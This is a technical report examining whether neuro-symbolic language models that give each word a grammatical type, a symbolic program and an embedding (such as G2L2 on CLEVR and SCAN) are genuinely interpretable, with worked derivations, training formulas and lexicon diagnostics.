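# Whether symbolic programs attached to learned word meanings make neural language systems more interpretable

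## What does it mean to give a word a program, and what is claimed for it?

A neural language model is a computer program that learns from examples how to process text. It works on numbers, so it represents each word, or piece of a word, as an embedding, which is a learned list of numbers (a vector), usually hundreds of entries long. Training adjusts these lists until words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists, which makes embeddings very useful. But a person can't easily tell from a list of numbers what the model has learned about a word such as "mathematics".

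Some neuro-symbolic models, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, store each word with a grammatical type and a short symbolic program. Where the program must connect to images or other data, they also store an embedding. Their builders say that a person can read what such a model has learned. How far that holds depends on which part of the model the person reads and what they expect to learn from it.

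### Why embeddings are hard to read

*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) measured how hard word vectors are to interpret by giving crowd workers an odd-one-out test on two standard sets, GloVe and word2vec. Each vector has 300 positions. For each position tested, workers saw the four words with the highest values there and a fifth word with a low value, and were asked which word didn't belong. If the position stood for some topic or property, the four words would belong together and the fifth would stand out. Workers were right 22.97% of the time for GloVe and 26.08% for word2vec, compared with 20% for guessing. One of the positions that matter most in word2vec's vector for "mathematics" had ore, greens, badminton, hymns and clay as its top words.

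The vectors still carry meaning, but it lies in the list as a whole rather than in its separate positions. Subramanian and colleagues point out that similar words still sit close together. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.46 on a similar test of a text-search model's 768-number vectors, and suggests a reason. Such models compare vectors by the angle between them. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every angle unchanged, so nothing in the training lines up a particular position with a particular idea.

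Both experiments got much higher scores after a sparse autoencoder, a second network, re-encoded each vector as a list with only a few active entries. The scores reached 68% to 75% in the 2017 study and 0.86 in the 2025 one. The claim that nobody can read an embedding is therefore true of the raw numbers but too strong in general. According to *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), simple word counts were readable but ignored context, dense embeddings captured context but lost readability, and sparse autoencoders recover some of both. However, the reader is then looking at the output of a second tool. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, objects that such tools introduce approximation errors of their own and that developers usually discard them when the model is deployed. Giving words programs is an attempt to build the readable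 part into the model from the start.

### The entry for "shiny"

A compact example comes from a system that Mao, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Grammar-Based Grounded Lexicon Learning*, trained on pictures paired with questions and answers. What the system stores for one word is a lexicon entry. The one for "shiny" looks like this:

| Part of the entry | Content for "shiny" |
|---|---|
| Syntactic type | objset/objset |
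| Semantic program | λx. filter(x, SHINY) |
| Embedding | a learned vector attached to SHINY |

The syntactic type specifies what the word combines with, on which side, and what the combination yields. "Objset" means a set of objects. The slash means that "shiny" must combine with a phrase on its right that picks out a set of objects, such as "cube", and that the two together also pick out a set of objects. A backslash would mean that the phrase goes on the left. The notation comes from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), a theory of grammar that has a few general combination rules and keeps most of the detail in the word entries.

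The semantic program expresses the word's meaning as something a computer can run. The Greek letter lambda marks a function that takes an input, here named x. The program keeps only the members of x that are shiny. "Filter" belongs to a domain-specific language (DSL), a small set of operations that the designers chose in advance. Other operations count objects, look up an attribute such as shape, or find objects that have a certain relation to a given object, such as being to its left. The language is typed, so every operation accepts only certain kinds of input and returns a certain kind of output. Filter, for example, takes a set of objects and a concept, and returns a set of objects.

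SHINY, in capitals, is the concept. The name is only a label, and changing it to C17 would not affect how the model runs. Which objects the model treats as shiny depends on the concept's embedding, which is a vector. When the program runs on a picture, a part of the model called the executor compares this vector with a vector for each object in the scene and gives each object a probability of being shiny. The link between a symbol and the things to which the model applies it is called the symbol's grounding.

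Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, turn the same idea into a general definition. They write a neuro-symbolic concept as a triple of parameters, program and neural networks. For "orange" that gives

⟨{x}, filter(x, ORANGE), {ORANGE}⟩

with one parameter, the familiar filter program, and one embedding. "Left-of" takes two parameters, x and y, and its program tests the pair against an embedding for LEFT-OF. Verbs need more. The program for "put-left-of" has a condition that must hold beforehand (the robot is holding x), a condition that must hold afterwards (x is left of y), and a controller that produces the movements. It is handier to keep the word "concept" for the capitalised symbol alone, and to call the whole package an entry.

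The examples also show that a readable program can leave part of a word's meaning in components that are not readable. The programs for "shiny" and "orange" are identical except for one name. They show that both words express properties that narrow down a set of objects, but the entire difference in meaning between the two words is in the vectors. The program for "put-left-of" shows when the action applies and what it should achieve, but the movement itself is inside the controller.

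### What counts as interpretable

Researchers do not agree on a definition of interpretability. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the capacity of a network's internal processes or outcomes "to be inspected or explained to humans". The paper also places representations on a scale from the hidden vectors of a neural network to pure symbols with an exact formal meaning. It does not provide a test for interpretability.

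Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) propose a test of interpretability in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*. A person can run the model on an input and translate the result into human terms, or translate the input into human terms first and work out the result themselves. The model is interpretable to that person if both routes always give the same result. For "shiny", the person would first let the model filter a picture and note which objects remain, then read SHINY as the English word, look at the picture, and pick the objects themselves.

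Interpretability is therefore relative to a user, because a translation that helps a linguist may not help a nurse. It also comes in degrees, because the two routes can agree on some inputs and differ on others. Nobody can check it exhaustively. Even a ten-by-ten picture of black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, roughly 10³⁰, so agreement on a set of examples leaves almost all cases untested. Barbiero and colleagues argue that concepts make the check manageable, since a person can verify a few named variables instead of all the pixels. Their argument requires each name and its translation to cover the same objects, a condition that matters a great deal for SHINY.

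In this report, interpretability means that a given person can inspect some part of a model and correctly work out from it what that part does. The word "correctly" matters because an explanation can be convincing without being true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. If developers train a second network to write justifications for a model's decisions, using human-written ones as examples, its texts will sound sensible, but nothing guarantees that they describe how the model made those decisions. A judge who relied on such a text when assessing a prediction of reoffending might be worse off than with no explanation.

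Asking people whether explanations help does not show whether those explanations are faithful to how a model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have no connection with how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against assuming that models described as "inherently interpretable" really are. Attention weights, the scores by which many language models weight parts of their input, were once considered inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg expect strict faithfulness to be out of reach and want researchers to measure degrees of it.

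A symbolic program attached to a text does not necessarily show how a model produced it. In *From Dependency to Compositionality*, Pareschi (2026) runs text from four large language models through an existing CCG parser, which assigns types and lambda programs much like the ones above. "John loves" receives the type S/NP, a sentence that still lacks a noun phrase on its right, and the program λx. love(john, x). The procedure covers 97.7% of 2,922 generated sentences. Pareschi says that this reconstructs the output and is not a claim that the language models use such a grammar internally. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a similar warning about methods that extract logical rules from trained networks, since the rules often approximate the model's behaviour rather than describe the computation that produced it. In the grounded lexicon, by contrast, the executor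 runs the program itself, so a reader who follows the program follows steps that the model took.

Explaining a single answer is different from describing what a model has learned. Yang draws this distinction for neural networks in general and compares it to the one between physiology and anatomy in medicine. Anatomical work studies parts that behave consistently across inputs, while physiological work follows one computation from input to output. A model with word programs allows some of both. People can read its lexicon before the model is given any picture. Its execution trace lists the operations run for one question about one picture, with the output of each.

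Traces are good for finding errors. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) gives an example from CLEVR, a benchmark of questions about scenes of simple shapes. A system that combines a pretrained model with a program wrongly answers "rubber", and the intermediate symbols show that it mistook the material of a green cylinder. The trace explains this mistake, but a single trace cannot show what the system has learned, such as whether it confuses materials in general, only on cylinders, or only on this cylinder.

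### The claim and its parts

Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) made a bold early claim in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*. They built a predecessor that turns a question into a program and runs it on a structured description of the scene, and they wrote that this offers "full transparency to the reasoning process". In the grounded-lexicon paper, Mao and colleagues refer to the "strong interpretability of the syntactic types and semantic programs" that their model learns, a phrase that covers the types and programs but not the vectors. They use it in a closing paragraph on broader impact, where they suggest that this property could help to reduce biases. Elsewhere they call the entries "human-interpretable" and inspect them to find out why some training runs go wrong. Their experiments measure how accurately the model answers after little training data or on new combinations of words, rather than how interpretable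 it is.

In *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, three of the same researchers (Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2026) emphasise four advantages: data efficiency, compositional generalisation (coping with new combinations of familiar parts), continual learning, and transfer of a learned concept to another task without further training. Interpretability does not appear in the abstract. In the manuscript of the article, Mao and colleagues mention it in passing and list it, near the end, among advantages that they have "not fully discussed". Evidence for the four advantages is not evidence of interpretability, because a model can learn quickly and generalise well even if its symbols mean something that no reader would guess.

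The most careful current statement comes from a working group at an October 2026 workshop of the CNRS, the French national research organisation. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) write that neurosymbolic models "can typically be regarded as interpretable by design" on two conditions. First, the complexity of the symbolic reasoning must be bounded, because a person can follow a program of six steps but not one of six million. Second, the neural and symbolic components must agree on what the symbols mean. Otherwise, a model can fall into a reasoning shortcut, in which it gives right answers using symbols that do not mean what their names suggest. Even when both conditions hold, they add, the explanation is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not show how the neural part arrived at its symbols.

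This is the considered opinion of a working group, and the paper reports no experiment testing it. The claim is also weaker than "by design" suggests. A designer can keep programs short, but whether SHINY has come to mean shiny depends on the particular model and training run, so someone has to check it after training.

"These models are interpretable" therefore contains at least four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

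1. The program structure is readable. Someone who knows the notation can open the entry for "shiny" and see that the word narrows down a set of objects.
2. The operations do what their names say. Filter filters and count counts. Mao and colleagues write these operations as fixed functions, whereas neural module networks, a related family of models, use a neural network for each operation.
3. The symbols mean what their names say. SHINY picks out the shiny objects, in unfamiliar pictures as well as in the training set.
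4. People gain usable understanding. They can predict what the model will do, find its errors, or correct them.

Readable structure is the easiest of the four to show, since looking at the notation is nearly enough, but a system can have it and fail the other three. Usable understanding is the most demanding. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that the whole field should judge its results by whether they enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. A lexicon that everybody can read but nobody can act on would fail by that standard. Success with users, however, would not show that the operations and symbols match their names, since the invented system with the punctuation marks also helped its users.

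## How does a model get from word entries to an answer?

The entry for "shiny" comes from Grammar-Based Grounded Lexicon Learning (G2L2), a system by Mao and colleagues. To answer a question about a picture, G2L2 looks up an entry for each word, combines the entries into one program, and runs the program on the picture. It learns its entries without being given word meanings or labels for the objects' colours and shapes. How much a person can learn by reading the entries depends on which parts came from this training and which the designers wrote, so it helps to follow one question through the whole system.

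### Where the design comes from

G2L2 takes its grammar from CCG. CCG's usual types are linguistic: N for a noun, NP for a noun phrase and S for a sentence. *CCG Diffusion* (2026), a paper on generating images from text, explains that an adjective has the type N/N. This corresponds to objset/objset, G2L2's type for "shiny". A transitive verb has the type (S\NP)/NP, which means it takes its object on the right, then its subject on the left, to form a sentence.

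A computer can learn a lexicon of this kind from examples. *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form* (Zettlemoyer and Collins, 2012) describes a 2005 method that learns from sentences paired with logical formulas. One training pair is "what states border texas" and λx.state(x) ∧ borders(x, texas), which stands for everything that is a state and borders Texas. The pair doesn't show which word contributed which part of the formula, so the method first generates far too many entries, pairing every sequence of words in the sentence with every meaning that its rules can extract from the formula. From "Utah borders Idaho" it gets the correct entry for "borders", but also one in which "borders" is a name for Idaho. It then parses the training sentences, keeps only the entries that appear in the best correct parses, and adjusts a weight for each.

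On a set of questions about US geography, this method proposed about 394 entries per training example and kept about five. It translated 79% of all the test questions into exactly the right formula, and 96% of the ones it could parse.

Like Zettlemoyer and Collins's system, G2L2 proposes many entries and learns their weights in training. But their system needed a hand-written formula for every training sentence. Its symbols came from a database in which "state" already had a fixed list of members, so it had no grounding to learn, and a symbol could not come to mean something other than its name.

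Matuszek, FitzGerald and colleagues (2012), in *A Joint Model of Language and Perception for Grounded Attribute Learning*, moved from databases to physical objects. They trained a system on images of objects on a table, people's descriptions of some of those objects, and labels showing which objects each sentence described. The system jointly learned a CCG parser and visual classifiers for colour and shape. It created new classifiers for unknown words, and training determined whether each word was matched to a new classifier or an existing meaning. However, the system first needed a small set of examples with hand-labelled formulas and classifier outputs, and its grammar covered only combinations of simple properties, such as green and triangular.

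G2L2's direct predecessor, NS-CL, learned from pictures with questions and answers, without labelled formulas (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019, *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*). A neural parser turns the question into a program, and a fixed executor runs the program on the picture. People can read the program, but they can't see which word contributed which operation, because the parser first compresses the whole question into a single vector. NS-CL also relies on a hand-coded list of concept words, which classifies "red" as a property of objects, "right" as a relation and "shape" as an attribute. G2L2 keeps the executor, with small changes, and replaces the neural parser and the word list with a learned CCG lexicon.

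### From words to a program

G2L2 uses the slashes of CCG but builds its types from kinds of data. The basic types include sets of objects (objset), integers, truth values (bool) and single words, such as the name of a colour. If X and Y stand for any two types, f for a function and a for its input, two rules do most of the work:

X/Y with program f, followed by Y with program a, gives X with program f(a)

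Y with program a, followed by X\Y with program f, gives X with program f(a)

Each rule joins two neighbouring phrases whose types fit and, in the same step, applies one phrase's program to the other's. The program's structure therefore follows the sentence's structure. Another rule uses "and" to join two phrases of the same type.

Types can also nest. In "cubes right of the green object", the word "right" has the type objset\objset/objset. It takes a set of objects on its right (the green object), then another set on its left (the cubes), and returns a set of objects.

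Now take the question "How many shiny cubes are there?" Mao, Shi and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for Grammar-Based Grounded Lexicon Learning*, print the entries that G2L2 learned for a very similar one, "Are there any shiny cubes?" There, "are" and "there" have empty entries, which can combine with any neighbour and add nothing to the program. "Any" has the program λx.exist(x), which checks whether a set has any members. For the counting question, suppose that "many" carries the count and "how" is empty:

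| Word | Syntactic type | Semantic program |
|---|---|---|
| how | empty | empty |
| many | integer/objset | λx.count(x) |
| shiny | objset/objset | λx.filter(x, SHINY) |
| cubes | objset | filter(scene(), CUBE) |
| are | empty | empty |
| there | empty | empty |

The operation scene() returns all the objects in the picture, so the program for "cubes" keeps the cubes among them. "Cubes" supplies the set that "shiny" needs on its right. Putting the program for "cubes" in place of x gives a phrase of type objset with the program

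filter(filter(scene(), CUBE), SHINY)

"Many" also takes a set of objects on its right. It combines with "shiny cubes" and yields an integer:

count(filter(filter(scene(), CUBE), SHINY))

The empty words drop out, and this is the program for the whole question. Read from the inside out, it takes all the objects, keeps the cubes, keeps the shiny ones among them, and counts those. The same entries could not combine in the order "cubes shiny", because "shiny" would have no set of objects on its right.

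The program for this question would be the same if "how" meant counting and "many" had no meaning, so we can't tell from the answer which of the two words means counting.

### From a program to an answer

Before the program can run, the system must turn the picture into a list of objects. A pretrained object detector draws a box round each one. A second network then converts the contents of the box and the whole image into a vector for that object. It needs the whole image because properties such as size and position depend on the surroundings.

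G2L2 represents a set of objects as a list of scores between 0 and 1, with one score for each object in the picture. Each score gives the probability that the object belongs to the set. Filter takes one such list and returns another, using the formula

bᵢ = aᵢ · σ(⟨oᵢ, e⟩)

Here aᵢ is the score of object i in the incoming set, oᵢ is the object's vector, e is the concept's vector, and bᵢ is the new score. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. It is large when the vectors point in similar directions. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), in which e is the constant 2.718…, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It turns an inner product of 0 into 0.5, 2.2 into about 0.9, and −2.2 into about 0.1.

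Mao and colleagues run the program for "How many shiny cubes are there?" on an imaginary picture with three objects. Comparing the objects with the vector for CUBE gives the scores 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, and comparing them with SHINY gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The execution trace looks like this:

| Step | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| scene() | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| filter by CUBE | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
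| filter by SHINY | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

Count adds up the last row and returns 0.97. According to the scores, object 1 is probably a cube but not shiny, object 2 is probably shiny but not a cube, and object 3 is probably both. A person who took the likeliest reading of each score would answer "one". The program's total is close to that, but 0.16 of it comes from objects 1 and 2.

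The scores have to be soft because training changes each number in the model slightly, in whichever direction reduces the error in the answer. If objects were either in or out of a set, a slight change to the vector for SHINY would usually leave the count unchanged, so it wouldn't show which direction reduces the error. With soft scores, raising the shininess of object 3 by 0.01 raises the count by 0.009. Training can therefore use an error in the final number to correct the vector for SHINY, even without labels for which objects are shiny.

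The executor's operations are fixed, and everything specific to a picture reaches them through the vectors. To check whether a set has members, for example, NS-CL takes the highest score in the set. To find an object's colour, it compares the object with every colour concept and returns a probability for each.

To filter a set, G2L2 multiplies the two scores for each object, whereas NS-CL takes the smaller one. In the example above, NS-CL's rule would give scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and a count of 1.1. Both rules are established ways of extending "and" to values between true and false. Mao and colleagues chose multiplication because it suits G2L2's learning method.

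They also removed an operation called "unique", which picks out the only member of a set and could have served as the meaning of "the" in "the red object". In their view, "the" might need a different kind of meaning in a phrase such as "what is the color of", and G2L2 allows each word only one entry. The operations for relations and attributes now select the single object themselves. This simplifies learning, but the program no longer shows that step of the reasoning, so readers have to know how the designers wrote those operations to realise that it takes place.

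### Learning the entries from answers

At the start of training, G2L2 doesn't know whether "shiny" is an adjective, a noun or a preposition. The designers wrote ten templates for questions about pictures, and G2L2 creates a candidate entry for every word from every template:

| Use | Syntactic type | Semantic program |
|---|---|---|
| Noun for any object | objset | scene() |
| Noun for one kind of object | objset | filter(scene(), ?) |
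| Adjective | objset/objset | λx.filter(x, ?) |
| Preposition | objset\objset/objset | λx.λy.relate(x, y, ?) |
| Preposition with roles swapped | objset\objset/objset | λx.λy.relate(y, x, ?) |
| Checking existence | bool/objset | λx.exist(x) |
| Counting | integer/objset | λx.count(x) |
| Asking for an attribute | word/objset | λx.query(x, ?) |
| "And" | special | λf.λg.(λx.intersect(f(x), g(x))) |
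| "Or" | special | λx.λy.(λz.intersect(z, union(x, y))) |

Each question mark stands for a missing concept. For each word, G2L2 replaces the question marks with new concepts that no other word shares: a property of objects, a relation and an attribute. The vectors for these concepts don't mean anything yet. "Shiny" starts with candidate entries in which it is a property like "red", a relation like "left", or an attribute like "colour".

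Prepositions have two templates because the order of arguments matters in relate(a, b, c), which keeps the members of set a that have relation c to b. In "cubes right of the green object", the word "right" takes the green object as its first argument and the cubes as its second. The phrase describes the cubes, so it needs the template that swaps the two arguments, since the other template would return the green object.

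Each candidate entry has a weight, written τ, which training can raise or lower. A derivation is one complete way of choosing entries for the words and combining them into a program. Mao and colleagues make its probability depend on the total weight of its entries:

p(derivation) ∝ exp(sum of the τ of its entries)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the probabilities of all the derivations of a question add up to 1. If a question had only two derivations, with total weights of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be in the ratio e² ≈ 7.39 to e⁰ = 1, so the heavier one would have a probability of about 88%.

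The model then runs the derivations on the picture and compares their results with the correct answer. Writing dₖ for derivation k and ℓₖ for the error in its answer, training tries to reduce

L = Σₖ p(dₖ) · ℓₖ

which is the average error, weighted by probability. This formula uses the final answer and nothing else. It has no term for whether "shiny" received the right template, or whether SHINY picks out the shiny objects.

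Suppose the correct answer to the question about shiny cubes is 1, and the model gives two derivations equal probability. The first treats "shiny" as an adjective and returns 0.97. The second treats "shiny" as an empty word, counts all the cubes and returns 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.8. Their squared errors are 0.0009 and 0.64, with an average of about 0.32. Differentiating L shows that training raises the total weight of a derivation when its error is below the average and lowers it when its error is above. The adjective entry therefore gains weight. Training also adjusts the vectors to bring the first derivation's answer closer to 1.

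These two kinds of learning depend on each other. The adjective entry produces better answers only if the vector for SHINY is already somewhat right, and the vector receives useful corrections only if the model gives the adjective entry some probability. G2L2 overcomes this problem by starting with questions of about six words and gradually adding longer ones, up to about 20. NS-CL used a more elaborate schedule, which also began with pictures of only a few objects. Mao and colleagues found that without this limit on objects, NS-CL's perception network stayed close to random guessing even on the simplest questions.

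Learning from answers can also reward a wrong program. The NS-CL paper gives the example of a red object that is to the left of both a sphere and a cube. A program that selects the object to the left of the cube then gives the right answer to a question about the object to the left of the sphere. In a large enough collection of pictures, the cube and the sphere will sometimes have different objects to their left, so the wrong program will give a wrong answer and training will reduce its probability. This protection depends on the training data containing such pictures.

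The rule of one entry per word limits the language that G2L2 can handle. Mao and colleagues trained it on the CLEVR benchmark, keeping 208 of its 425 question templates. They excluded words with several meanings, questions that refer back to an earlier phrase, questions about whether things are the same, and comparisons of numbers. They also describe their treatment of "or" as an ad hoc fix, because the operations were too limited to express its meaning properly. G2L2 answers about 98% of the remaining questions correctly.

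Mao and colleagues also trained G2L2 on SCAN, a collection of written instructions paired with sequences of actions. For example, "turn left twice and run" is paired with two left turns followed by a run. Here the operations create a single action, join two sequences, or repeat a sequence. A search automatically generated the templates, which were all the programs with at most three operations and two inputs, subject to a few other limits. Combining these programs with the permitted word orders gave 178 candidate entries for each word. None of them contains a concept vector, so learning a word in this domain means settling on one of the 178. Most but not all training runs settled on the correct entries.

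### Why the model cannot try every combination

The simplest way to train G2L2 would be to run every derivation of every sentence, but there are far too many, even though many combinations of word entries fail because their types don't fit together. A five-word instruction with 178 candidate entries for each word has 178⁵ combinations, or about 180 billion, before those failures are excluded.

Parsers have long used the CKY algorithm to avoid repeating work. It starts with single words, then combines them into stretches of two words, then three, and so on up to the whole sentence. For each stretch, it tries every way to split it into two shorter ones and reuses their stored results. The parser therefore works out the meaning of "shiny cubes" only once, however many longer phrases contain it.

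This is not enough for G2L2, because the number of results still multiplies. If one phrase has 20 possible programs and its neighbour has ten, the two together can have 200. G2L2 therefore uses a modified version called CKY-E2 (E2 for "expected execution"). As soon as part of a program has all its inputs, the model runs that part on the picture. Later operations use only the resulting scores, regardless of which program produced them. So if two programs differ only in parts that have already been run, CKY-E2 merges them and carries forward a weighted average of those parts' results.

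Mao and colleagues illustrate this with the phrase "right of the green object". In the sensible reading, "green" is a property, and the phrase describes things to the right of the green objects. In another reading that the templates permit, "green" is a relation between something called "the" and something called "object". Both readings look for things to the right of some set of objects, and they differ only in how they find that set. Running the two inner parts gives two lists of scores, v₁ and v₂, with weights τ₁ and τ₂. In the formulas of the supplement, the merged list and its weight are

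v = (exp(τ₁) · v₁ + exp(τ₂) · v₂) / (exp(τ₁) + exp(τ₂))

τ = log(exp(τ₁) + exp(τ₂))

With weights of 2 and 0, the merged list is 88% v₁ and 12% v₂. Its weight is log(7.39 + 1), or about 2.13. Because probabilities depend on exp(τ), the logarithm gives the merged program exactly the two programs' combined share. The paper's main text gives the weight as τ₁ + τ₂, which would multiply the shares when it should add them.

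The supplement also has a small numerical example, in which a model processes ONE PLUS_ONE MUL_THREE. The model assigns probability 1 to ONE meaning 1, but for each of the other words it gives equal probability to "add 1" and "multiply by 3". The four derivations give 3, 4, 6 and 9, which average 5.5. CKY-E2 reaches the same average with less computation. ONE PLUS_ONE is either 2 or 3, so the algorithm stores the average, 2.5, with a share of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. MUL_THREE then turns 2.5 into either 3.5 or 7.5, which again average 5.5. A plain sum of the two τ values would have given the stored result a share of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

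Merging readings early, by averaging their scores before the next operation, gives the right average only for certain operations. It works when the operation adds a number to each score or multiplies each score by a number, but not when it takes the smaller of two scores. Suppose two readings give an object scores of 0.2 and 0.8, and the next filter has a score of 0.5. Taking the minimum for each reading gives 0.2 and 0.5, which average 0.35. Averaging first gives 0.5, and the minimum is then also 0.5. Multiplication gives 0.25 in either order, which is why G2L2 multiplies where NS-CL takes the minimum. For operations without this property, such as quantifiers, Mao and colleagues suggest using the merged result as an approximation.

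With merging, the work grows roughly with L³M, where L is the number of words in the sentence and M is the number of candidate entries per word. For five words and 178 candidates, L³M is about 22,000. The true number of steps differs by some constant factor but is still far below 180 billion.

During training, the scores that pass from one operation to the next can be a blend from several programs, including absurd ones that treat "green" as a relation. Anyone watching the model learn may therefore see scores that no single readable program produced. The blend comes close to the result of one program only when one set of entries has most of the weight. After training, G2L2 can take the most probable parse of a question and run its program, so the trace contains only that program's steps.

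### What the designers supply and what the model learns

Training G2L2 takes less human labelling than training its predecessors. The 2018 system by Yi and colleagues needed example programs and labelled objects, and NS-CL needed the list of concept words. But G2L2 still starts with a good deal of built-in knowledge. For questions about pictures, its parts come from these sources:

| Part | Where it comes from |
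|---|---|
| The eight operations, such as filter and count, and their arithmetic | Designers |
| The ten templates for word meanings | Designers |
| The rules for combining phrases, and the limit of one entry per word | Designers |
| The object detector | Separate training, before G2L2 sees any questions |
| The template that each word takes | Learned from answers |
| The vector for each concept | Learned from answers |
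| The weights of the networks that connect concepts to images | Learned from answers |

"No labels" applies only to words and concepts, not to the detector. G2L2 follows NS-CL in using a pretrained detector, and Mao and colleagues trained the one in NS-CL on 4,000 generated images with a box marked around every object.

The program λx.filter(x, SHINY) is easy to understand largely because people wrote both the template and the filter operation before training began. The only readable part that training added is the choice of this template, out of ten, for the word "shiny". The rest of what the model learned about the word is in vectors and network weights. In the navigation domain, the model learns only which of 178 entries to choose for a word, so a person can read everything it learned about that word in the chosen entry.

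## What can be read from a trained lexicon?

Some of G2L2's training runs on SCAN went wrong, and Mao and colleagues examined the learned lexicon entries to find out why. Their diagnosis is the strongest support for the claim that people can read what such a model has learned. But SCAN is unusually well suited to this kind of reading because it has no pictures, so nearly all of a word's meaning is in its type and program.

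### A wrong type for "and"

SCAN is small. Its commands use 13 words, and a grammar of only 20 rules generates all of them, according to *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022). The entries below are in G2L2's notation. They are worked out from SCAN's definitions rather than copied from a trained model, and they use only types that the designers permit:

| Word | Syntactic type | Semantic program |
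|---|---|---|
| jump | V | jump() |
| right | V\V | λx.concat(rturn(), x) |
| twice | V\V | λx.repeat(x, 2) |
| around | V\V/(V\V) | λf.λx.repeat(f(x), 4) |
| and | S\V/V | λx.λy.concat(y, x) |
| after | S\V/V | λx.λy.concat(x, y) |

V and S both stand for a sequence of actions, but other words can still modify a V, while an S is a finished command. "Concat" joins two sequences. "And" and "after" have the same type. Both take the phrase on their right first, as x, and then the phrase on their left, as y, and they differ only in which of the two sequences they put first. "Around" takes a direction word as input, and "run around right" means turning right and running, four times. Anyone who knows the notation can work out from these entries what the model will do with "jump around right twice".

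Mao and colleagues trained G2L2 on SCAN 100 times. In 74 runs it reached 100% accuracy on the training commands, and the other runs averaged 94%. The most significant fault they found in the failed lexicons was in the entries for "and" and "after". These words need the type S\V/V, but G2L2 sometimes learned V\V/V, which takes the same inputs and differs only in its result.

The command "jump and run twice" shows why one letter matters. SCAN defines it as one jump followed by two runs. With the wrong type, the words can combine in two ways:

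- "Twice" modifies "run", and "and" then joins "jump" to "run twice". The result is JUMP RUN RUN.
- "And" joins "jump" to "run", which gives another V. "Twice" accepts any V on its left, so it repeats the whole phrase. The result is JUMP RUN JUMP RUN.

With the correct type, "jump and run" is an S. "Twice" needs a V on its left, so the second combination fails and only the first remains.

More training could not have taught the model to prefer the right reading as long as it kept the wrong type. G2L2 calculates a derivation's probability from the weights of its entries, and both derivations use the same four entries, so they are always equally probable. A reader can also predict from the faulty entry which other commands the model might misread, such as "jump and run left", where "left" could turn the agent before the jump instead of before the run.

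Inspection succeeded here, but only in a limited way. Mao and colleagues learned from training accuracy that a run had failed, before they read any entries. They then retrained with new random weights until a run reached 100%, instead of correcting the letter by hand. If they had corrected it and the model had then reached 100%, they would have shown that the fault they read was the whole cause. They also do not report how many of the 26 failed runs had this fault.

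The reader also needs to know the task. In English, "jump and run twice" is ambiguous, and V\V/V is a sensible entry for the word "and". The entry is wrong only by SCAN's definition, so someone who checked the lexicon against their own understanding of English might well have accepted it.

### The same inspection on pictures

On CLEVR, G2L2's program for "shiny" refers to a vector called SHINY, a name taken from the word before training began. If someone swapped the trained values of SHINY and RED, every type and program in the lexicon would stay the same, but the model would pick out red objects when asked about shiny ones.

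Inspection can still find some faults here. If training had settled on the preposition template for "shiny", a reader would see it at once, just as Mao and colleagues saw the wrong type for "and". But the entry would not show a fault in the vector, or an interesting fact about a correct one. For example, CLEVR's questions use "shiny" and "metallic" for the same material, but G2L2 gives each word its own concept, so a reader can't tell from the two programs that the words are synonyms.

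Words that ask for an attribute, such as "colour", are a partial exception. For these, Mao and colleagues use a vector that indicates which concepts belong to the attribute. Each position stands for a named concept, so a person could check whether the model groups RED and PURPLE under colour. The named concepts still depend on vectors that nobody can read in this way.

In the published CLEVR lexicon entries for "Are there any shiny cubes?", "any" has the existence test, while "are" and "there" are empty. An English speaker would probably put the test in "are there", since "Are there shiny cubes?" means the same thing. Counting questions help explain the difference. In "How many shiny cubes are there?", neither "are" nor "there" has a set of objects on its right, so an existence test would have nothing to apply to. Each word has only one entry, which must work in both kinds of question, so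 the test has to go on "any".

Because its entries for "are" and "there" are empty, this lexicon cannot handle "Are there shiny cubes?" as a yes-or-no question, and the program would return a set of objects instead. The entries are a good guide to what the model does, but they don't reliably show what the English words mean.

An empty entry is itself hard to interpret. It may mean that a word adds nothing to the question, or that the operations cannot express what the word adds. Mao and colleagues name "are" as a word that their operations cannot represent, and the gap affects the entry for another word, "or". Take "How many objects are blue cubes or red spheres?" Someone reading the English would say that "or" puts the blue cubes and the red spheres together, and that "are" connects them with "objects". In G2L2, "are" is empty, so "or" has to do both jobs:

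λx.λy.(λz.intersect(z, union(x, y)))

The union combines the two sets, and the intersection then keeps the members of z, the set on the left, that are also in the union. Part of the program for "or" therefore expresses the meaning of "are". A reader who took each entry as an account of one word would misunderstand both words, even though the program for the whole question is correct. The missing operation for "the" similarly hides a step.

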